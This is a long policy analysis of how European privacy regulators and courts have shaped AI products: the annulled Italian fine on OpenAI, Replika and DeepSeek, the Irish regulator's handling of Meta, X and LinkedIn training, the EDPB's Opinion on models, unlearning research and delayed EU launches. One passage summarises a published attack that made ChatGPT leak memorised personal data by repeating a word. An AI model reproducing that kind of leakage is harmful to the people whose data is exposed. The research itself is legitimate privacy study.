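The Garante argued that this change affected only ongoing infringements. It had passed two questions about such infringements to Ireland: whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule, and whether legitimate interest was a valid legal basis for the training. It said the other infringements were complete before February 2024 and remained its responsibility.

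The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment in the EU before an authority has taken its final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing infringements, but the judge took its statement that such questions "mainly" concern them as a remark about which cases are most common. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the substance of an infringement before knowing which authority could punish it, and could split one case among several authorities. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

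In June 2026 the law firm ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Until it does, Europe has no final ruling on how OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because the annulled Italian fine was the only final decision by any European authority on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same paper notes that, days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. In terms of the economic theory, both judgments lower the expected cost of carrying on.

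### The Irish office

OpenAI's most effective defence against the fine was changing its corporate structure. ADVANT Nctm calls the country a company chooses, and how quickly it obtains recognition there, a "strategic lever for risk management". Because a new lead authority takes over even pending cases, a lab under investigation has a reason to obtain recognition quickly, and the investigating authority has a reason to decide before it does.

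OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's stop order, and said that it had been planning the move before the data leak, so the dates do not show that it went to Ireland to escape the Garante. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary goes too far when it credits regulatory pressure for OpenAI's European presence and says that none of this would have happened voluntarily. The design of the GDPR is a better explanation, since it rewards any company that picks a single base in the EU. Ireland is also English-speaking, has a favourable tax system and hosts other American technology firms. Pressure from several authorities may have encouraged OpenAI to complete the move, which took almost eleven months from the founding of the subsidiary to its recognition.

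The Garante cited the Board's view that an establishment must be a real operation with a lasting purpose, so renting an office is not enough. OpenAI made the Irish company responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The reorganisation therefore had some substance, although it did not require any change to ChatGPT.

An Irish office also protects a company less against a stop order than against a fine. The Court of Rome noted that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, so the Garante could try to halt ChatGPT in Italy temporarily.

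### Did the stop order or the fine move OpenAI?

The Garante fined OpenAI eighteen months after the April 2023 changes to ChatGPT, so the fine cannot have caused them, but the prospect of one could have contributed. The GDPR's penalties were available from the start, the investigation stayed open, and a company that corrects its conduct can receive a lower fine, as OpenAI did.

Seventeen days after the Garante set seven conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy, OpenAI reported that it had met them all. The information campaign was due on 15 May, after ChatGPT was back online, and the Garante judged it so poor that it made up a large part of the fine. This difference is what one would expect if being shut out of the Italian market was the main pressure on OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had no marketing department at the time and needed the Garante's approval for the campaign's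 content. OpenAI also met the September deadline for age verification after returning to Italy, though the Garante had kept the option of closing the service again.

Lost Italian revenue was probably too small to explain how quickly OpenAI responded. If the 440 Italians affected by the data leak were also 1.2% of the Italian subscribers active at the time, there were about 37,000 active subscribers, who paid OpenAI about $730,000 a month at $20 each. The true figure would be higher, since some subscribers were offline during those nine hours, but a month's absence would still have cost far less than the GDPR's maximum fine, which is never below €20 million.

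The Italian order mattered more as a precedent than for its effect in Italy. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own inquiries into ChatGPT in spring 2023, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. If those countries had copied the order, OpenAI would have lost much of the EU while demand was growing fastest. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy that March, most of whom paid nothing but might have subscribed later or turned to a competitor.

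The GDPR had some effect before any regulator acted. OpenAI and its outside lawyers began documenting their case for legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT launched, and finished a first draft on 24 February. In mid-March the company mentioned legitimate interest in its privacy policy. The Garante considered all of this too late and too vague, and there was still no age check and no way for non-users to object. The Garante's stop order then led OpenAI to turn part of this paperwork into features that people could use.

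### Replika and DeepSeek

Luka, the company that makes Replika, received its stop order on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before OpenAI did. Replika lets users create a virtual friend or partner, and the Garante objected that it did not check ages and could expose children to sexual replies. It also saw risks for emotionally fragile adults. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on conditions that included better information and age checks. In April 2025 it nevertheless fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of the order, the company had no valid legal basis for processing personal data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age verification. It also found the age checks Luka had since introduced deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

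Within days of the stop order, Replika users in other countries also found that their virtual partners refused erotic conversation, a change that the Garante's conditions do not explain. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the app had never been meant for erotic conversation. After protests, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. If the Italian order was the cause, one authority briefly changed the product for users around the world, but the evidence is mostly the timing.

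Luka added age checks before it was fined, which again suggests that orders change products sooner than fines do. The case also shows that a company may do little once it is allowed to return. A regulator can see within minutes whether an age screen exists, but needs technical tests to find out whether it keeps children out. Luka had no EU establishment that would have moved the case to another authority, so it could not use the argument that saved OpenAI from its fine.

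On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and issued its stop order on 30 January. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026.

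OpenAI had responded to this kind of order with new notices, forms and age checks, but DeepSeek offered the Garante no changes. A stop order threatens a company only if it wants the market and expects to be able to return with reasonable effort. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, the company had no European office, and it would have had to explain to a foreign regulator why it stored users' data in China, so staying out of Italy may have been its easiest response.

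The order restricted what DeepSeek did with the data of people in Italy, but it did not make the company's models unavailable there. DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters of its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can run a copy on its own servers without sending any data to China. That company then becomes responsible for the personal data it handles.

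## Training on Europeans' personal data: Meta, X and the Irish regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta, X and LinkedIn because all three run their European business from Dublin. In 2024 and 2025 the DPC changed what data each of them could use to train AI models, without fining any of them for the training. It stepped in before Meta and LinkedIn started training, when a company can still change its dataset easily, whereas the Garante had acted against ChatGPT after millions of people were already using it.

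### Meta's eleven-month delay

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023, according to Kroet (2025). In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. Meta relied on legitimate interest, so it would use the posts of everyone who did not object. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

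The first organised resistance came on 6 June, when noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the data protection authorities of eleven countries (Harte, *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used*, 2024). Eight days later Meta paused the plan. The DPC (2024) attributed the pause to its own "intensive engagement" with the company, but Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had also asked for a pause (ICO, *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI*, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these pressures mattered most. Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the outcome a "step backwards for European innovation".

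Nobody had ordered Meta to stop, but it had good reasons to wait. Any of the eleven authorities could have tried to impose an urgent ban in its own country, and a later finding that the training was unlawful would have affected a finished model. Waiting meant losing some months of European data and delaying Meta's European products, but continuing would have put the model itself at risk.

The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI training, which the EDPB gave in December 2024. Meta revised its plan, sent the DPC new documents in February 2025 and set 27 May 2025 as the start date for training, eleven months after the original date. The plan covered past and future posts, photos and comments, according to *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) by the Maltese regulator, the IDPC.

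The DPC (2025) lists the changes Meta made. Meta notified all users in 2024 and 2025 and gave them more time to respond. It simplified the objection form, put it inside the apps in every European country and kept it open for more than a year. It told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which keeps the posts out of training. It also updated its de-identification (removing details that point to a particular person), dataset filtering and output filters.

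Most of these measures let people keep their data out of training, and only the filters and de-identification affect the data of those who do nothing. The DPC's accounts do not give the number of objections, so outsiders cannot tell how much smaller the training set became. If Meta uses the same model everywhere, an objection in Lyon slightly changes what a user in Chicago gets, even though the objection form is for Europeans. This fits the prediction that changes to training data affect users worldwide, while changes to the interface affect only local users.

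The DPC has never declared the training lawful, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. In May 2025 the DPC expected Meta to report that October on whether the safeguards worked. By the time of the annual report, Meta's report was instead due when it completed a training run with European data. This suggests that Meta had not finished such a run by the end of 2025, although the DPC does not explain the change.

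German courts have refused to stop the training by emergency order. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected an application by the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia on 23 May 2025, four days before the start date. After a summary review, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. So the measures the regulator had obtained from Meta helped the company in court. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application because the matter was not urgent enough. Neither decision settles whether the training is lawful.

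### X and LinkedIn

X had already been processing its European users' public posts since 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court under a section of the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows it to seek the suspension of processing in urgent cases, the first time a lead authority had taken such a step. The DPC (2024) announced that X had agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

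The case ended on 4 September, less than four weeks after it began. According to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X’s AI tool* (2024), it ended because X had agreed to keep to its undertaking permanently. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) and The Journal reported that, under the terms described in court, X had to delete the data collected in those twelve weeks for training Grok and could no longer process it for that purpose.

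The deletion of a dataset is a more tangible result than anything the Garante obtained from OpenAI, but the undertaking was narrow. It covered posts from one period, did not settle what would happen to any model already trained on them, and did not stop X from using later posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train generative models, which could end in a fine. That inquiry was not among the four large ones the DPC concluded in 2025. In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated.

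LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, is the clearest case of a regulator shrinking a training set. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it would train its own generative models on its European members' data from early November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period it would take them from. It also strengthened the measures that keep out the data of users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information on certain pages and groups, including trade union content. As with Meta, the DPC did not approve the plan. It saw no need to intervene further for the time being, but required a report on the safeguards within five months of the start of training.

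The DPC's reviews do not always lead to such substantial changes. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as booking a table, the DPC asked for a technical demonstration of its safeguards. The changes the DPC reports were to a help page and the notices users see when they start. These cost a company almost nothing, whereas LinkedIn's shorter data period leaves less data for training the model.

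All these accounts of what changed come from the regulator, which has an interest in showing that its method works. The DPC has the companies' documents but has not published them, and outsiders cannot inspect the datasets. Outsiders can more easily confirm that Meta waited eleven months and that X gave its undertaking in open court.

### When does a model contain personal data?

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) guides national authorities, which must take it into account but decide each case themselves. The DPC had asked whether a trained model contains personal data, how a company can demonstrate legitimate interest, and what unlawful training means for the finished model.

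The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so people have no right to have their data erased from a model that is anonymous. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data at all. The EDPB disagreed, saying that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though the model contains no records to look up.

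Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person whose data went into training, that anyone could extract that person's data from the model itself or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the lab or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time and the available technology. It is therefore easier to show that a model is anonymous if only employees can reach it than if the public can use or download it. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

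This is a demanding standard for a frontier lab, because one person's telephone number could be enough to fail it if users can get the model to repeat the number. A lab can reduce the risk with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, though the noise usually makes the model less accurate. The lab also has to attack its own model, for example with membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Passing these tests is evidence only about the attacks the lab tried.

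If an authority cannot confirm from a lab's records that the lab took effective measures to make a model anonymous, it may find that the lab has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A lab that claims anonymity without good records may therefore be worse off than one that admits its model contains personal data and defends its legal basis for processing that data.

### Passing the legitimate interest test

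If a lab's model is not anonymous, the lab needs a legal basis for running it as well as for training it. When a lab relies on legitimate interest, the EDPB applies the GDPR's test by asking whether the interest is legitimate, whether the processing is necessary to pursue it, and whether the interests or rights of the people whose data is used override it.

A lab that wants to train an assistant on posts from public forums must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and not speculative. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as a possible example of such an interest, so the lab should have little difficulty meeting these conditions.

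Necessity is harder to show. The lab has to explain why it could not reach its goal just as effectively with less personal data. If a model trained without any personal data would serve the purpose, the processing is unnecessary. A lab could replace real names and email addresses with invented ones. The EDPB considers this substitution particularly suitable for language models, since the actual names often do not matter.

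In the balancing step, the authority considers how sensitive the data are, how many people the processing affects, what could happen to them and what they could reasonably expect. Someone who posted in a forum in 2009 could hardly have foreseen that the post would be used to train a chatbot. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. Meta can notify its own users, but a lab that scrapes the web has no relationship with most of the people whose text it collects.

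If the balance goes against the lab, it can add safeguards to change the result, but only measures that go beyond what the law already requires count. The EDPB's examples include an opt-out that requires no reasons, a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, and filters that stop a model from repeating personal data. Several of Meta's changes match these examples.

| Point to prove | What the lab would build | What it would document |
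|---|---|---|
| The model is anonymous | Selection of sources, filters before training, methods that limit memorisation, output controls | Addresses of sources, analysis of likely attackers, ratio of training data to parameters, results of attacks |
| The interest is legitimate | Nothing | A precise statement of the purpose |
| The data are necessary | A reduced dataset, for instance with invented names | Why less personal data would not do |
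| People's rights do not outweigh the interest | Opt-out before training, delay before use, exclusion of sensitive websites and those that refuse scraping | The balancing assessment, preferably published, and the notices to users |

Sensitive data are the largest gap in the Opinion. The EDPB did not analyse the GDPR's special protection for information about health, religion or political views, but it cited a strict ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read literally, the ruling would make most web-scale training unlawful, however good a lab's legitimate interest assessment is.

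### If the training was unlawful

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the lab, temporarily restrict the processing or order the lab to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the lab to delete the whole dataset or even the model. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved, what erasure would cost and whether the lab could repair the damage, for instance by retraining.

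After a breach, the consequences for the model depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. If the lab itself runs a model that contains unlawfully processed data, the earlier breach counts against its claim to a legitimate interest in running the model. Another company that adopts the model must make an appropriate check of how the lab trained it. A bank, for example, could not ignore a published decision against its supplier, so the lab might also lose business customers.

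If a lab trains a model unlawfully on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. Authorities can still punish the lab for the training. This gives labs a strong reason to invest in anonymity, but it also weakens deterrence, because a company could break the law while building a model and still benefit from it. The strict test for anonymity limits this risk if authorities have the technical skill to apply it.

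### Why erasure is hard

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Each adjustment starts from parameters that earlier texts have already changed, so to remove one person's posts exactly, an engineer would have to know how every later adjustment would have gone without them. The reliable way to find out is to retrain the model without those posts.

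Even if a lab deletes the posts a person identified and retrains the model, the new model may still give the same facts about that person. It may have learned those facts from a newspaper article, a friend's comment or a copy of the original page.

In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to delete a person's data with less retraining. They divided the training data into separate portions, trained a small model on each and combined the models' answers. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on that person's data. The method guarantees removal, but each model learns from a fraction of the data, and a frontier lab gains much of its advantage from training one model on all of it.

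Labs therefore rely mainly on filtering data before training and blocking output afterwards. Filtering is the only one of these methods that keeps information out of the parameters from the start. Programs can recognise email addresses and telephone numbers fairly well because these follow patterns, but they have more trouble with a story that identifies someone without naming them. Filtering also cannot help a person who objects after training. Too much filtering makes the product worse, since an assistant trained without any text about politicians or scientists is of little use.

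An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It is quick to install and works even for people who complain after the model has been trained. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who shares it. The information stays in the model, so the filter gives no protection if someone obtains the parameters.

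Restrictions on a model's behaviour can also fail without any theft. The EDPB cites an attack that Milad Nasr and colleagues published in November 2023. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and began to output passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

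Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters to try to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. A common method reverses the training signal for the unwanted text and continues ordinary training on other text so that the model keeps its general abilities. The EDPB suggests that people should be able to report a model that repeats their data, with enough detail for the lab to reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques.

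Experiments have found that unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. This should not have restored the other facts if they had been removed, but the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in their main training. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested quantization, a routine compression that stores each parameter with fewer digits. Models that had kept about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge recovered to 83% after strong compression, because rounding undid the small changes that unlearning had made.

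Later methods may do better. The results matter more when a company publishes its model's parameters, because anyone can then retrain or compress the model. Users cannot do this when a lab keeps the parameters on its own servers, so unlearning combined with an output filter may protect people reasonably well. Under the EDPB's test, a lab that relied on unlearning would have to show that people are unlikely to recover the data. Keeping data out before training is easier to prove, which may be why the DPC concentrated on it with LinkedIn and Meta.

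### The proposed GDPR amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to cover AI training. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, the simplification package that also included the AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The GDPR changes have moved more slowly. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A separate exception would allow some processing of sensitive data for AI.

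Member states at first rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, and they left it out of the 21 May version, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In July, Ireland took over the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, and the article then returned. The Council approved its position on 21 October with a version of the article, now numbered 88bis.

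noyb objects that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happens in the context of AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group argues that the Council's safeguards merely repeat duties that the GDPR already contains, including the right to object. The September draft that The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes is less sweeping. It allows such processing "in accordance with" the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. If that reading holds, regulators could still demand notices, opt-outs and filters, though companies would have a stronger argument against an authority that rejected the legal basis altogether.

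The exception for sensitive data could matter more to frontier labs. They already rely on legitimate interest, which the EDPB accepts in principle, but they have no good answer to the strict ruling on mixed datasets. The Council supports the exception with added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Depending on its final wording, the exception could let a lab train on web text that contains stray health or political information without showing that each person had made it public.

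The Council also wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add a provision on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes the principle that the same data may be personal for a company that can identify the people in it but not for an independent recipient that cannot. Labs might try to extend this principle to models by claiming that a customer who cannot realistically extract anyone's data from a model is not processing personal data.

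None of this is law yet. In March, national leaders called for agreement on the simplification proposals by the end of 2026. But negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, and it had not done so when the Council settled its text in October.

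## Delayed and withheld releases

Missing launches are the easiest response to regulation for outsiders to observe, because companies announce where their products are available. Companies seldom explain why they left a country out. A count of model releases roughly measures how often Europe has had to wait, and the assistants that several companies launched elsewhere but not in Europe in 2026 give some idea of why.

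### 375 model releases

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, compiled 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. For its report, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), the researchers identified releases that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never reached them, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

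They found that 11% of the releases came late to the EU or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI counted 68 cases of delay or non-release. It attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three are in neither group in GovAI's summary. The total of 68 also seems to count the two markets separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would then be counted twice, so the number of different models affected could be little more than 41.

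On that reading, regulation was the main reason that roughly 8% to 11% of all releases reached the EU late or not at all. GovAI calls its attributions tentative, but at least 22 of the 56 cases it attributed to regulation would have to be wrong before regulation stopped being the main cause of most late or missing EU releases.

GovAI found that few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time, as ranked by the research institute Epoch AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. In the spring of 2024, the EU waited 71 days for web app access to Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but European developers could use it in their own software from the first day.

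The GDPR may be a reason for this difference. Anthropic is usually only a processor when a business connects its own software to Claude, but it is the controller for consumers who use the web app.

### Which laws caused the delays

GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater obstacles than text models. A photograph or voice recording can identify a person without a name, and developers cannot remove faces as easily as telephone numbers. This partly supports the prediction that European law first affects the features that need the most personal data.

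The gap between the EU and the UK is harder to explain by differences in the law, because Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators being slower to explain how the rules apply to language models. Meta's experience fits this account. The company announced in September 2024 that it would resume training on British users' posts, but did not do the same in the EU until May 2025.

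Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK. Clearer rules may have helped. The European Data Protection Board published its Opinion on AI models in December 2024, and the Irish regulator let Meta's training go ahead in May 2025. GovAI also suggests that companies had more reason to launch widely as they grew from research organisations into businesses with compliance departments and customers everywhere. Both changes happened in the same years, so the decline in delays alone cannot show how much each contributed.

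The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This finding is limited because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the period. Labs risked little by ignoring those duties then, since the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that one of the researchers, John Lidiard, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they write AI rules.

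Judging causes from public sources probably overstates how many delayed and withheld releases are due to regulation, because companies have a reason to blame a law they want changed and little reason to announce that they are short of chips. But comparing releases in Europe and the United States misses some of regulation's effects. No gap appears if a lab postpones a launch everywhere while its lawyers prepare for Europe, or if it removes a feature worldwide.

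GovAI's figures also cover only four firms, all of which have large European businesses and lawyers to support them. The figures therefore don't measure how often a smaller developer, or one with no European office such as DeepSeek, decides that releasing in Europe is not worth the effort.

### Llama's European exclusion

Meta's high rate is partly due to how it distributes its Llama models. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so Meta cannot block access by country as it can with an app, and can only refuse permission in the licence.

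In July 2024, a month after pausing its plan to train on Europeans' posts, Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta would still offer a text-only model in the EU and would release the multimodal models in Britain. Meta suggested the problem was how long EU regulators took to interpret the GDPR, rather than the law itself. This is plausible because Britain has a similar law, although Meta did not specify its concerns.

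Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under a licence that withholds the rights to its multimodal models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with the models. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model processes images, so the new family, unlike Llama 3.2, has no text-only model for EU developers to use instead.

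The exclusion therefore depends on where a developer is based, and has little to do with whose data the model contains. A start-up in Lyon may not build on Llama 4 even for American customers, while a start-up in Boston may sell its Llama product in Lyon. The clause does nothing for a European whose photograph is in the training data, but it reduces Meta's own exposure in the EU. Staying out of a market is normally a company's most expensive option, but here it costs Meta almost nothing because Meta earns little directly from giving a model away.

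### What the list of excluded countries reveals

The countries a company leaves out of a release are a clue to its reasons. The AI Act and the EU's laws on digital platforms do not apply in Britain or Switzerland, but both countries have data protection laws close to the GDPR. If a company excludes Britain along with the EU, the AI Act is an unlikely cause and data protection law a more likely one. Excluding the EU but not Britain suggests that the cause is a law only the EU has, or the way EU authorities apply a shared one. A launch only in the United States is little evidence that European law is the reason, because Canada and Japan are left out too.

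When OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT, in 2024, it left out the EU, Britain and Switzerland. Data protection, or general caution about a new product in Europe, explains the EU delay better than the AI Act, which is a common explanation. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, listed the Act as the law cited for the delay. Oona Lagercrantz of the think tank CEPA described the worry that the software might recognise emotions from speech, which the Act restricts. But the Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, and it did not start until February 2025, after OpenAI had launched the feature in the EU.

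The test has a weakness because companies often manage the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Britain and Switzerland as one region, with the same staff and terms. A company might then keep a product out of all of them because of a rule that applies only in the EU. If a company also withholds a product from Britain, the AI Act is a less likely cause but still a possible one.

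### Four assistants launched without Europe

In early 2026, frontier models reached Europe on time, but the assistants built on them often did not. These assistants read a user's email and calendar, remember preferences and carry out tasks on websites without step-by-step instructions.

| Assistant | First launch | Left out at first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | September 2026 | EEA, UK, Switzerland | Available in all three |
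| Google's Gemini Spark, now Gemini Tasks | May 2026 | EEA, UK, Switzerland, Nigeria | Missing in all four |
| Meta's Muse | September 2026 | EU, UK and many other countries | In the UK since 24 November, not in the EU |
| Apple's Siri AI | Announced June 2026 | EU (on iPhone and iPad), China | Missing on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, available on Macs |

OpenAI's assistants, called dots, had the shortest delay. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that dots would reach the EEA, Britain and Switzerland, less than three months after the first launch. The same day, OpenAI introduced a privacy centre where users can see and manage what dots may access and do. European regulators tend to ask for this kind of page, but OpenAI offered it to everyone and did not connect it with the European launch. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for purchases,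 is still limited to the United States. Because it is also unavailable in Canada and Australia, its absence from Europe does not show an effect of European law.

Google has made Europe wait longer. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported in July that subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan were getting Spark everywhere except the EEA, Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria. In September, *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Google had not explained the delay. Europeans were paying for the same subscription tiers without the feature Google was using to promote them.

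In November Google renamed the agent Tasks and made it free in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. It extended the free version to 190 countries and territories on 2 December, but Infobae's *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks* (2026) reported that the same four markets still did not have it, though the company expected Europe to follow.

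Britain, Switzerland and Nigeria are outside the AI Act, so the Act explains Google's list poorly. Data protection law explains it better, but a strict law alone does not account for the exclusions. The European Commission has formally recognised the protection of personal data in Argentina, Japan, South Korea and, for businesses, Canada as comparable to the EU's, and Google launched in all of them. Argentina is among the 190 countries, according to La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google, ya está disponible* (2026). The excluded countries may differ in the risk that an authority will act. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024 in a case that concerned personal data. One country is weak evidence for this idea, and Google may have left Nigeria out for another reason.

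Meta's case looks different because Britain got the product before the EU. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) appeared on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, on 24 November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reported that two British regulators had talked to Meta before the launch. The Information Commissioner's Office obtained Meta's commitment to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and the Competition and Markets Authority said its talks had led to fairer terms and conditions. Neither regulator had issued an order. Meta's quick British launch with some regulatory assurances suggests that it would accept similar conditions for the larger EU market if it could learn what they were.

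By the rule of thumb, Muse's absence from the EU suggests that EU law or its enforcement is the reason. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, prohibits Meta from combining personal data from its main services without the user's consent, and Muse can connect to Instagram and works inside WhatsApp. Meta says that it stores what each Muse learns on a separate virtual computer and not in its other services, which should make it easier to comply with this prohibition.

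But Meta is still adding countries one at a time, so it may just not have reached the EU yet. Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026) and UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico* both describe November launches with local partners, including property listing websites in Australia and a cinema chain in Mexico. Signing up partners takes time in every market, though Muse can use a company's ordinary website if the company has no connection to it. Language is a weak explanation for Spain's absence, since Muse already works in Spanish in Mexico. The case for a legal cause will be stronger if Meta keeps launching Muse elsewhere but not in the EU.

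### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Apple is the only one of the four companies to name a law. On the day it presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, it published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, a press release that blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This EU law places special duties on very large platform companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". One duty, interoperability, requires a gatekeeper to let rivals' products work with its operating system as effectively as its own products do. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and the iPad, but not the Mac's.

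Siri AI can read what is on the screen and act inside other apps. If it can do this on an iPhone, the DMA gives rivals such as ChatGPT a claim to the same access. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) reports Apple's objection that EU regulators want it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to send messages and make purchases without the user's continuing control. Attackers could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords or photographs. Apple proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants would safely reach the same functions. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission rejected the plan.

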